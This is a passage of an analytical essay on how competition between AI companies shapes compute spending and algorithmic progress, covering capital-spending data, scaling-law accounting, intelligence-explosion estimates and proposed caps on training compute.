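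A laboratory can also avoid experiments by learning from companies that have already run them. Denain and Wu note that ideas spread through papers and rumours, that researchers can study a rival's model to work out how its developers built it, and that knowing something is possible saves a search. A laboratory can also distil a rival's model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, more than it accused DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese companies, of collecting.

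Copying makes experiment compute look less important than it is. Suppose a leading company spends a billion dollars to find out which of a hundred ideas works, and a follower reads about the successful idea and confirms it for ten million. An analyst who looks at the two companies separately will see similar progress from very different budgets and conclude that compute hardly matters. But the follower also relied on the leader's experiments, so cutting them would have slowed both companies.

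If followers replace many of their experiments with copying, they should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, since its share is 22.6 percent and OpenAI's is 9.6 percent. Z.ai's share, 12.3 percent, is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's would be too without its video models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. A follower may also use more compute for experiments than it needs to, because it wants to catch up with the leaders in finding new ideas.

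Chip controls could provide a better test, since they change a laboratory's compute without changing its researchers. But slower releases would not necessarily mean slower discovery, because with half as many chips, a training run of the same size takes twice as long even if researchers find new ideas at the same rate. By Greenblatt's rule, a laboratory's experiment compute would have to fall almost fivefold to halve the pace of its research. If the laboratory lost access to its rivals' models at the same time, it would be hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from having fewer chips and how much from no longer being able to distill those models.

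## How far competition explains the growth in compute spending

Companies might have bought just as much compute without rivals. The effect of rivalry is hard to isolate because paying customers, faith in scaling and plentiful cash also gave companies reasons to spend during the same years.

### Training runs and capital spending since 2022

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. If GPT-4 used $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, near the middle of Aschenbrenner's range, frontier training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and about fourfold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI. The low end of that range would imply that growth sped up after GPT-4, and the high end that it slowed down, so there is no clear break in the fivefold yearly trend.

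Growth in capital spending by large technology companies did speed up. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, reports that the total for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta rose from 23.8 billion dollars in 2015 to 94.2 billion in 2020, or 32 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates from the filings of those four companies and Oracle that their capital spending grew 72 percent a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 66 to 78 percent.

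Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* provides a baseline for 2022, though it covers a wider group of data-centre operators. Their quarterly spending rose almost 180 percent in three years to 142 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2025, so it must have been about 51 billion in the third quarter of 2022.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over 210 billion dollars of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend 720 to 740 billion in 2026, compared with 416 billion in 2025 and 251 billion in 2024. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, plans to spend up to 88 billion.

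These totals are a loose guide to the compute that matters for algorithmic progress. The companies don't disclose how much of the money goes to AI, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used by cloud customers or for selecting the posts and advertisements that social media users see. OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold that year, while the world's AI compute grew threefold.

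### How much of the growth is money

Compute also grows because chips get cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. The total computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so spending on them must have grown about 1.7-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 57 percent of the growth and better performance per dollar for the rest.

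Money matters more for the largest training runs. Their cost has risen 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for 78 percent of the fivefold annual growth in compute. Part of that increase comes from using the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027 and would then need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

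Rivalry between AI companies can directly explain only the part of compute growth that comes from spending. It may affect the rest indirectly, since high sales give chipmakers more money to develop better chips.

### What executives say

On an earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Axios' *Tech's AI message to Wall Street* (2024) reports that executives also expected to find other uses for any surplus servers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar case in October 2025, saying that Meta could use any excess capacity to improve its recommendations and advertising, according to Newsio (2025).

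A standard formula for choosing capacity under uncertain demand shows what this argument does and doesn't require. Let $u$ be the cost of being one unit short and $o$ the cost of having one unit too many. The company should build until

$$P(\text{demand} \le \text{capacity}) = \frac{u}{u+o}$$

If a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus, the company should build enough to meet demand in 80 percent of possible futures. If customers it turns away would go to a rival and stay there, raising the ratio to nine, it should build for 90 percent. Servers that are easy to reuse also raise the ratio, by lowering the cost of a surplus. But a monopolist would also lose profit by turning customers away, so Pichai's argument could be correct in a market with no competition. In this example, competition explains only the extra capacity needed to go from 80 to 90 percent.

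Executives talk about customers more often than about rivals. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, as saying in October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Amazon's Andy Jassy told analysts the same week that he expects the company's cloud division to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Shareholders would rather hear about waiting customers than about an arms race, so the fact that executives rarely mention rivals on these calls is weak evidence that rivals don't matter.

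In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital calls the cloud companies a "ruthless oligopoly" and argues that they must invest now rather than wait to see how AI develops, because they have a cloud market worth $250 billion a year to defend. This is a plausible account of their incentives, but Sequoia offers it as an interpretation and doesn't estimate how much less they would have spent without this pressure.

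### Customers, scaling laws and cash

Customer demand is the strongest alternative explanation, at least for 2026. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48 percent. Todd estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Chip rental prices had been falling by around 30 percent a year, but they rose about 30 percent in early 2026 even though supply was expanding quickly.

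Existing demand explains the earlier spending less well, because the companies were building for customers they expected to have. In September 2025, Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* reported that hyperscale companies' capital spending had grown 72 percent over the previous year. Their total revenue had been growing by an average of 10 percent a year.

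Some of the cloud companies' customers are also racing each other. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI considers them the most likely cause of the tight supply in 2026. When Amazon builds a data centre to fill an order from Anthropic, it is responding to demand, but Anthropic may have placed the order to keep up with OpenAI.

Scaling laws gave developers a reason to train larger models well before ChatGPT. Kaplan and colleagues published theirs in 2020, when frontier training compute was already growing at about its present rate. Rivalry after 2022 therefore probably didn't raise that rate by much, but it may have kept it from falling. If the cost of a training run rises 3.5-fold a year, it rises 150-fold in four years, and a company with no competitors might at some point have delayed its next model.

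Cheap borrowing doesn't explain the timing well, because spending rose sharply while interest rates were high. But the companies had a lot of cash. S&P Global (2026) calculates that in 2021 the firms in the S&P 500 share index held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital investment, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. They have been drawing down that cash since, partly to pay for data centres.

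That source of money is now shrinking. Epoch AI found that the five largest spenders' cash from operations was growing 23 percent a year while their capital spending grew 70 percent. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Companies have borrowed to cover the difference. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that the five largest data-centre companies issued 136 billion dollars of debt in 2025 and nearly 200 billion in the first half of 2026. A company that borrows this heavily while its share price falls must badly want the capacity, but the reason might be its customers or its rivals.

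### Evidence that could separate rivalry from demand

The order in which companies raised their spending is a first test. The table gives yearly changes based on Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* and the guidance collected by Fitzgerald.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +45% | +83% | +56% | +44% |
| Google | Roughly flat | +63% | +74% | +113% to +124% |
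| Meta | Cut | +40% | +84% | +87% to +101% |
| Amazon | Cloud division cut | Cloud division doubled | +61% | +63% |

Microsoft, as OpenAI's partner, increased its spending first, and the other three companies followed a year later. They could have been responding to Microsoft, or all four could have seen the same opportunity, with Microsoft seeing it sooner. Building also takes time, so some of the spending in 2024 probably reflects decisions made in 2023.

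Microsoft then paused its expansion in late 2024, slowing construction, giving up leases and telling investors that spending growth would slow. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. Google and Meta still sped up their spending in 2025. If each company mainly matched the others' spending, a pause by the largest spender should have made them more cautious. However, the pause was short, and Microsoft was also giving up its exclusive claim on OpenAI's business, which left more of it for competitors to win.

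*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds a sharp change in spending at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft from 2023, but no comparable change at Apple, even though Apple had plenty of cash. Having cash was therefore not enough to make a company spend it on AI. However, Apple doesn't rent out computing power, so it had no cloud customers to serve or cloud business to defend.

Some deals between competitors look more like ordinary business than a race. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Google also supplies chips to Anthropic while competing with it. A company that cared mainly about having the best model would be reluctant to supply a competitor with the compute to build a better one.

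Meta, by contrast, had no cloud business to pay for its data centres when Platformonomics reviewed its 2025 spending. Zuckerberg had promised "industry-leading levels of compute", a goal that makes sense only relative to other companies. According to *Big Tech Is Spending More Than Ever on AI* (2025), he said in October 2025 that Meta's advertising business was running in a "compute-starved state" while AI research got more resources. Demand from existing customers can't explain that choice, but a belief that AI will eventually be very profitable could.

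A better test would use events that change one company's capacity without changing the demand for AI. In October 2026, for example, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by 5 billion dollars because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. If competitors mainly try to match Microsoft, they should slow their own building slightly, whereas if they mainly respond to customer demand, they should build more to serve the customers Microsoft couldn't. But a competitor might also build more because it saw a chance to get ahead, so even this test isn't decisive. The effect of one delay worth less than 1 percent of the four companies' spending is also far too small to measure. An economist would need many such events, and no published study appears to have tried this.

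The closest work consists of theoretical models. *The AI investment race*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms competing for a few dominant positions. The model uses real balance-sheet and deal data and points to overinvestment. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) has a simpler model in which firms often invest as much as they can, and for most of them the investment doesn't pay off. Because both models assume a contest, they can show how a race would lead to overspending, but not how much of the actual spending comes from one.

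Another approach is to ask whether the spending would pay for itself. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls cloud companies' spending "partly defensive" and says that for the investment to be worthwhile, AI revenue must cover depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital. With 730 billion dollars of spending, a 10 percent cost of capital, and the six years over which Google writes off its servers, the revenue needed is about 195 billion dollars a year before power and staff costs, or somewhat less if one allows for buildings that last longer. Spending that clearly met this condition would make sense even without rivals, but a failure to meet it could equally result from rivalry or too much optimism.

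### Better algorithms also raise spending

Algorithmic progress and growth in compute can each cause the other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies usually spend "more, not less" on it, because a more intelligent model is worth so much. Josephson quotes him as saying that companies put the entire saving into smarter models and are limited only by their financial resources.

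Whether spending rises depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Let $p$ be the price of compute and $A$ the efficiency of algorithms, so that a unit of effective compute costs $p/A$. Suppose that when this cost falls by 1 percent, companies buy about $\varepsilon$ percent more effective compute. Their total spending $S$ is then

$$S \propto \left(\frac{A}{p}\right)^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1, companies use every efficiency gain to get more effective compute and spend the same as before. Amodei's claim requires $\varepsilon$ to be above 1, though not far above. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips improving by 49 percent, effective compute gets about 4.5 times cheaper each year. Even without rivalry, an $\varepsilon$ of 1.35 would then raise spending by 69 percent a year, almost exactly as fast as capital spending has grown. Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$,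 so this shows only that Amodei's mechanism could be large enough to matter.

Later events fit the claim. DeepSeek's efficient models alarmed investors in early 2025, and some feared companies would need fewer chips. But the four largest spenders raised their capital spending by 66 percent that year. Todd adds that the price of compute should move towards the value of the work AI can do with it. He estimates that an H100 rents for around 2 dollars an hour and can run about ten GPT-5-level AI workers. If better algorithms make those workers more useful, people will pay more for the chip, and investors will have more reason to build data centres.

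*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the result as a reinforcing cycle in which investment produces more capable systems, which attract users and further investment. In such a cycle, a correlation between compute and algorithmic progress doesn't show which causes the other. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold every year, the two trends look the same whether more compute produces the efficiency gains, efficiency gains attract more compute, or a third factor, such as a growing number of researchers, produces both.

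### How a race could produce less progress per chip

Competition may raise spending and still weaken the link between compute and progress, partly because companies keep results secret. Anthropic removed details from METR's report to avoid helping other developers, who may now have to run some of the same experiments themselves. If five companies with equal compute each spend half of their experiment compute on the same questions, together they learn as much as three companies that share their results. But if the overlap stays at half, doubling everyone's compute still doubles the number of different experiments, so secrecy slows the growth of discovery only while the overlap is increasing.

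Laboratories that don't discover an innovation first can limit their disadvantage by copying it. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In both cases, the followers still had to run experiments to work out which methods mattered.

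Serving users can also take chips away from research. If a company's compute grows fourfold in a year but the share it uses to serve customers rises from 30 to 60 percent, its compute for research and training grows only 2.3-fold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which adds to the pressure to move chips to serving. More efficient serving offsets some of this pressure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. A company desperate to catch up may also protect research at its customers' expense, as Meta did when it neglected its advertising business.

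A race also pushes up prices when chipmakers can't expand quickly. If two companies bid for the same chips, the winner pays more and the world has no more compute than before. So far the leading laboratories have been able to grow by buying chips that would otherwise have gone to others. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI had 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, extra bidding would help one of them mostly at the expense of the other, unless it also led to more chip factories.

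States can make the distribution of chips more unequal by denying them to rivals, as the United States does to China. When supply is tight, the chips that Chinese companies can't buy mostly go to other buyers, so the world's total may hardly change. Smuggling weakens the restrictions. Epoch AI found trade records consistent with more than $3 billion in chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

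Unequal distribution of compute can still reduce the number of discoveries. Suppose two equally skilled laboratories work on different ideas, each with 50 units of experiment compute. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, moving 40 units from one to the other lowers their combined pace by about 11 percent, because the larger laboratory gains less from the extra chips than the smaller one loses. If both had been running the same experiments, the loss would be smaller or might disappear. The payoff effect favors unequal distribution, since a laboratory with 90 units can train a much larger model.

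## Combining compute and algorithms in one forecast

A larger training run improves a model and also raises the compute-equivalent gain of any method whose advantage grows with scale. A forecaster who adds these two effects together counts the same improvement twice.

### The double count

In the earlier hypothetical, the old method has a scaling exponent of 0.08 and the new one has an exponent of 0.10. If every company already uses the new method, compute grows fourfold a year, and nobody invents anything, the gain over the old method still rises 1.41-fold a year because the runs get bigger.

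A forecaster who records that rise as algorithmic progress and multiplies it by the growth in compute finds that effective compute grows 5.7-fold a year. The forecaster then estimates how much a current model would improve with 5.7 times as much compute. The estimate should use 4 instead, because companies are giving the current method only four times as much compute.

Quadrupling compute removes 13 percent of the new method's reducible loss, but the forecaster predicts 16 percent, and the error compounds. After five years, compute has grown 1,024-fold and the reducible loss has fallen to 50 percent of its starting value. The forecaster expects effective compute to have grown 5,800-fold and the reducible loss to have fallen to 42 percent.

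The 5.7-fold figure correctly measures how much more compute the old method would have needed. Multiplying compute by 5.7 also removes 13 percent of the reducible loss on the old method's flatter curve. Forecasters can therefore multiply the two trends only if they use the same reference algorithm throughout.

A forecaster who keeps to one reference can still make a second error, which is to assume that the gain will keep growing 1.41-fold a year regardless of compute. If compute stops growing after those five years, the gain over the old method stops growing too, and models stop improving. The forecaster would wrongly expect another 5.7-fold improvement over the next five years.

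Both errors are easier to see if the gain $G$ over a fixed reference depends on compute $C$ and time $t$ separately:

$$\frac{d\ln G}{dt} = \frac{\partial \ln G}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial \ln G}{\partial \ln C}\cdot\frac{d\ln C}{dt}$$

The first term is what new methods add at a fixed amount of compute. The second is the payoff effect. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is $0.25 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.35$, or $\ln 1.41$. A forecaster who works from today's scaling curve should add only the first term to the growth in compute, because the curve already contains the second. If a new method has a better exponent, the forecaster also needs a steeper curve, because every later increase in compute will then be worth more.

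### What a race adds through each effect

The discovery effect belongs in the first term. Halving experiment compute cuts the pace of new innovations to 73 percent of its previous level if we use Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the source of the rule, also treats exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible, which would cut the pace to 81 and 62 percent respectively.

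Both effects can be combined in the example of a hypothetical company. Its measured progress against an old method is threefold a year, the product of a 1.41-fold gain from larger runs and a 2.12-fold gain from new innovations. Suppose that without rivals it would have had half as much experiment compute, and its training compute would have doubled over the year instead of quadrupling. For simplicity, assume that the new innovations give the same gain at every scale.

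| Growth over one year | With the race | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| Gain from larger runs, against the old method | 1.41-fold | 1.19-fold |
| Gain from new innovations | 2.12-fold | 1.73-fold |
| Measured algorithmic progress | 3.0-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Effective compute on today's scaling curve | 8.5-fold | 3.5-fold |

In this example, rivalry produces about a third of the progress measured on a logarithmic scale, and slightly more than half of that third comes through discovery. The assumption that rivals double a company's compute is illustrative, because no one has estimated the real figure.

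Through the payoff effect, race-driven spending widens the gap between current and old methods, but the model gets no better than today's scaling curve already predicts for a run of that size. The company loses this extra gain if it returns to smaller runs. Through the discovery effect, the spending produces new methods. These take longer to arrive, but the company keeps them if its budget later shrinks, and rivals can copy them.

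The 73 percent figure applies to a company that has half as much experiment compute at a given moment. A lasting fall in the growth rate of compute matters more. In an appendix to their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues let algorithmic progress depend on both labour and experiment compute, so its long-run rate is a weighted average of their growth rates. If research labour doubles every year and growth in experiment compute slows from quadrupling to doubling each year, the long-run rate falls to 69 percent of its previous value with Greenblatt's weights. In their main model, which leaves out labour, it falls to 50 percent.

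### How published forecasts treat the two inputs

The simplest forecasts make algorithmic progress a function of time, as do Aschenbrenner's estimate of half an order of magnitude a year and the historical fit by Ho and colleagues. METR's original extrapolation of task length treats everything, including compute, as a function of time. The AI Futures Project points out that such an extrapolation can't account for companies slowing their purchases of chips or AI taking over more of the research.

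*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used a model in which research labour was the only input to software progress. The group's later model added experiment compute, and this change alone moved the forecast for superhuman coding AI about a year later. Lower projections of compute and staff growth moved it back about another year. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE also include experiment compute. Both combine it with human and automated labour to calculate research effort, convert that effort into software efficiency, and multiply software efficiency by training compute.

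Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), fits in two lines. Software efficiency $S$ grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is human labour, $f$ is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and $C$ is compute. (The exponents here have nothing to do with scaling exponents.) The second line makes $f$ depend on effective compute, $CS$. Kwa gives labour between 12 and 35 percent of the combined exponent, which leaves compute with far more weight than in Greenblatt's rule. Halving compute would cut the pace of software progress to between 54 and 70 percent.

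Kwa found that changing labour's share hardly moves the forecast date, because labour and compute both grow quickly in the model. That result depends on the path Kwa assumes for compute, which grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The model takes this path as given, so it can show the effect of a slowdown, but not the effects of rivalry or of better algorithms attracting more investment.

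Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, to estimate how much a slowdown could delay AI progress. In their forecast, AI agents reach month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Because their model leaves out labour, these delays are close to the largest that the discovery effect could cause.

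All of these models leave out the payoff effect, because each uses a single software multiplier that is worth as much in a small run as in a large one. Whitfill and colleagues offer some support for that simplification. They plotted task length against training compute for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If one family's recipe had an advantage that grew with scale, its line would be steeper. A single slope fitted both families well, explaining 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences in level between them, and 95 percent after also adjusting for how far each model was from the Chinchilla ratio.

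But both families are modern transformers, so Gundlach and colleagues would also expect them to have similar slopes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a change as large as the move from LSTMs to transformers. It suggests that a forecast can omit the payoff effect if it covers two or three years of ordinary improvements, but not if it is calibrated on the whole period since 2012.

The omission does the most harm in calibration. Training compute and experiment compute have grown together, so a model fitted to historical data will attribute some of the benefit of larger training runs to experiments or researchers. This makes little difference while both kinds of compute keep growing. If they stop growing, the benefit from larger runs adds no further progress, but researchers keep making discoveries with the chips they have. The model would then predict too much progress because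 it overestimates how much those discoveries contribute.

Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that about two-thirds of AI companies' progress comes from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. By the same estimates, if researchers worked four times as fast, algorithms would improve 2.15 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.75 times as fast. But if half of the algorithmic share actually came from larger runs, which faster researchers can't increase, overall progress would be only 1.38 times as fast.

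### Can software improve explosively on fixed hardware?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, the better software does more research, and progress keeps speeding up without more chips or people. In the usual models, whether this happens depends on the returns to software research, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

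Economists estimate $r$ by dividing the historical growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The payoff effect inflates the numerator. In the hypothetical company above, removing the gain from larger runs lowers measured progress from 3-fold to 2.12-fold a year. The growth rate is the logarithm of this multiple, so $r$ falls by about 32 percent, and an estimate of 1.3 would become 0.9.

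In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that scale dependence creates a compute bottleneck. If most measured progress came from running a few innovations at ever larger scale, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not reproduce it by working harder. This bottleneck is separate from the one on experiments, because better judgement and smaller trials can stretch a fixed supply of experiment compute but can't provide the compute for a larger training run.

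In the other direction, earlier estimates of $r$ assumed threefold yearly progress, and Ho's best guess is now tenfold, which would roughly double $r$. On balance, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than before this analysis, but does not rule it out. Automated researchers might find innovations that help a lot at existing scales, or better training data and environments, whose benefits may depend less on scale. Ho suspects such innovations are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* concludes more firmly from Gundlach and colleagues' results that an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely or would be quite slow.

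Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence biases $r$ upwards. He argues that the bias is small if, as he thinks, companies measure progress by comparing a new model with the one they trained a few months or a year earlier, rather than with an LSTM.

In his example, whose numbers he stresses are all made up, a company trains its best model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of about 3-fold ($10^{26}$ divided by $3 \times 10^{25}$). The relevant test for an explosion on fixed hardware is to train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only $10^{25}$ FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match that smaller model, so the gain at constant compute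 is 2.5-fold.

Davidson's figures imply a gain that grows as $C^{0.26}$, almost the same as in the double-counting example. The bias is small here despite this strong scale dependence because only one year's growth in compute separates the two models, whereas a comparison with an LSTM includes all the growth since 2017. More frequent comparisons shrink the bias further. If the company compared models every four months, and the scale dependence arrived evenly over the year, the overstatement would fall from a factor of 1.33 to about 1.1.

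Real innovations probably depend on scale less than the ones in the example, where the gain grows so fast that the 2026 algorithms need a scaling exponent 26 percent higher than the 2025 ones. Three such years would double the exponent. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, all the changes between the retro and modern transformers raised the exponent by less than 5 percent. If compute tripled, an increase of that size would inflate a yearly comparison by a factor of only 1.05. By Tian and colleagues' formula, a company that adopted mixture-of-experts during the year would overstate its gain by a factor of about 1.12.

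Still, even a small bias could matter, because central estimates of $r$ are close to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits $r$ into two parts, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion. They are capability, the range of research tasks that AI can do (central estimate 3.45), and efficiency, the amount of research that a given stock of chips can produce (central estimate 1.07). Lowering the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, as in Davidson's example, cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. The same correction would lower Tadepalli's efficiency estimate to 0.81, so the central case would no longer be an explosion.

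That switch means less than it seems to, because the 95 percent interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurs in 49 percent of cases. The share is zero when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its assumed range and 85 percent when it is in the fastest fifth. Uncertainty about that rate is much larger than Davidson's correction. The simulations also leave out bottlenecks in training and experiment compute, and the compute in the model is used to run the automated researchers.

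Ho and Davidson can both be right because they are discussing different measurements. Ho's criticism applies to published estimates, which cover a decade or more and include the switch from LSTMs to transformers, while Davidson's defence applies to figures that companies calculate internally and don't publish. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from comparisons between successive models, but he can't confirm this and asks companies to release the data. Until they do, estimates of $r$ from public sources will have the larger bias.

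Davidson and Ho's overall forecasts are also fairly close. Writing for Forethought in 2025, Davidson put the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 percent, defining it as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Ho puts the chance of roughly the same event at about 15 percent.

Forethought's 2026 notes on scale dependence give one argument for lowering the estimate and one for raising it. The argument for lowering it, which Ho also makes, is that progress at fixed compute was slower in the past than people thought, so it will probably be slower in future. The argument for raising it builds on Forethought's warning about extrapolating from small budgets. If each level of compute has its own pool of worthwhile innovations, an explosion that began after training runs had reached $10^{32}$ FLOP might yield many methods that nobody can use today.

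This second case is a weaker argument for faster progress than the first. It removes a reason to expect slow progress but doesn't show that the later pools of innovations are richer. Forethought relies on analogies for that claim, such as the greater gains from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten. The argument still matters for the compute race, because if larger budgets open up new pools, companies that build a great deal of computing power before AI can do research by itself leave more innovations for automated researchers to find.

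Those researchers would also have to share the chips, a problem James Tillman and Davidson discuss in Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). In the runs of METR's model that reach near-full automation by 2030, each human or AI coder has much less compute than a coder has today. A million automated researchers with little compute each could test a million small ideas, but they might miss the next innovation as important as the transformer if its advantage appeared only in large trials.

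The newest forecasts raise a similar accounting problem. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their largest piece of evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they convert into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November. When they kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched this acceleration, the median date was February 2027.

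In that model compute follows a preset path, so any acceleration from AI has to come from AI labour. If Anthropic also gave its faster researchers more chips, as Tadepalli argued, matching the full 1.7-fold acceleration would make the AI in the model too capable. With Tadepalli's split, AI labour alone would have produced about a 1.4-fold acceleration. Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations, some of which don't use METR's figure, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the correction might delay their forecast without overturning it.

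### Limits on compute

Some proposals for slowing AI development would cap the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends a maximum of $10^{24}$ FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so the same cap would permit more capable models each year. It therefore also recommends restrictions on research, while conceding that these would be "controversial and normally a bad idea."

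If gains depend on scale, the cap would stay effective for longer, because developers under it could never do the large runs where those gains appear. The table shows how long it would take, at several of the rates from earlier sections, before a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could match what current methods achieve with $5 \times 10^{26}$, about the size of Grok 4's run.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the rate comes from | Years to close a 500-fold gap |
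|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | MIRI's guess for catch-up, 2023–2025 | 2 |
| 3-fold | The usual estimate | 6 |
| 1.9-fold | Forethought's calculation at $10^{18}$ FLOP, including the switch to transformers | 10 |
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han's experiment with recipes and data, up to $10^{19}$ FLOP | 14 |
| 1.17-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' scale-independent innovations only | 40 |

None of these rates was estimated for a world with a cap. The fastest includes gains from distillation, but under a cap developers would have no new large models to distil. They could still make a few quick gains at the start by distilling existing ones. The three slowest rates come from budgets at least 100,000 times smaller than the cap, where the supply of useful innovations may be different. The rate in the bottom row also excludes gains from better data. Six years is therefore probably too short if research continues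 as before, but forty years is not a safe assumption.

Evidence from recent models also suggests that a cap would have a large effect at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, allowing for each model's release date and developer. Higher training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier. This is a statistical relationship among models that developers chose to train, so it can't show what those developers would have achieved under a cap.

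A cap on individual runs would reduce the discovery effect much less. If final runs take about a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, moving that tenth to experiments would let a company run 11 percent more of them and speed up discovery by about 5 percent. Trials of up to $10^{24}$ FLOP would remain legal, and nearly all the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than that to develop. Companies could also keep racing to buy chips for experiments and for serving users. To slow discovery through compute, an agreement would have to limit each developer's total compute.

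A shortage of compute might also change what researchers look for. Josephson cites DeepSeek as a lab that was short of hardware and found algorithms that reached frontier performance without frontier compute. But DeepSeek's V3 model still used more than three times the proposed cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, and much of its saving came from a mixture-of-experts design whose gain appears to grow with scale. The cap would push researchers towards methods that work well in smaller runs. The historical record is weak evidence of how many such methods exist, because few people with large budgets have had a reason to look for them.

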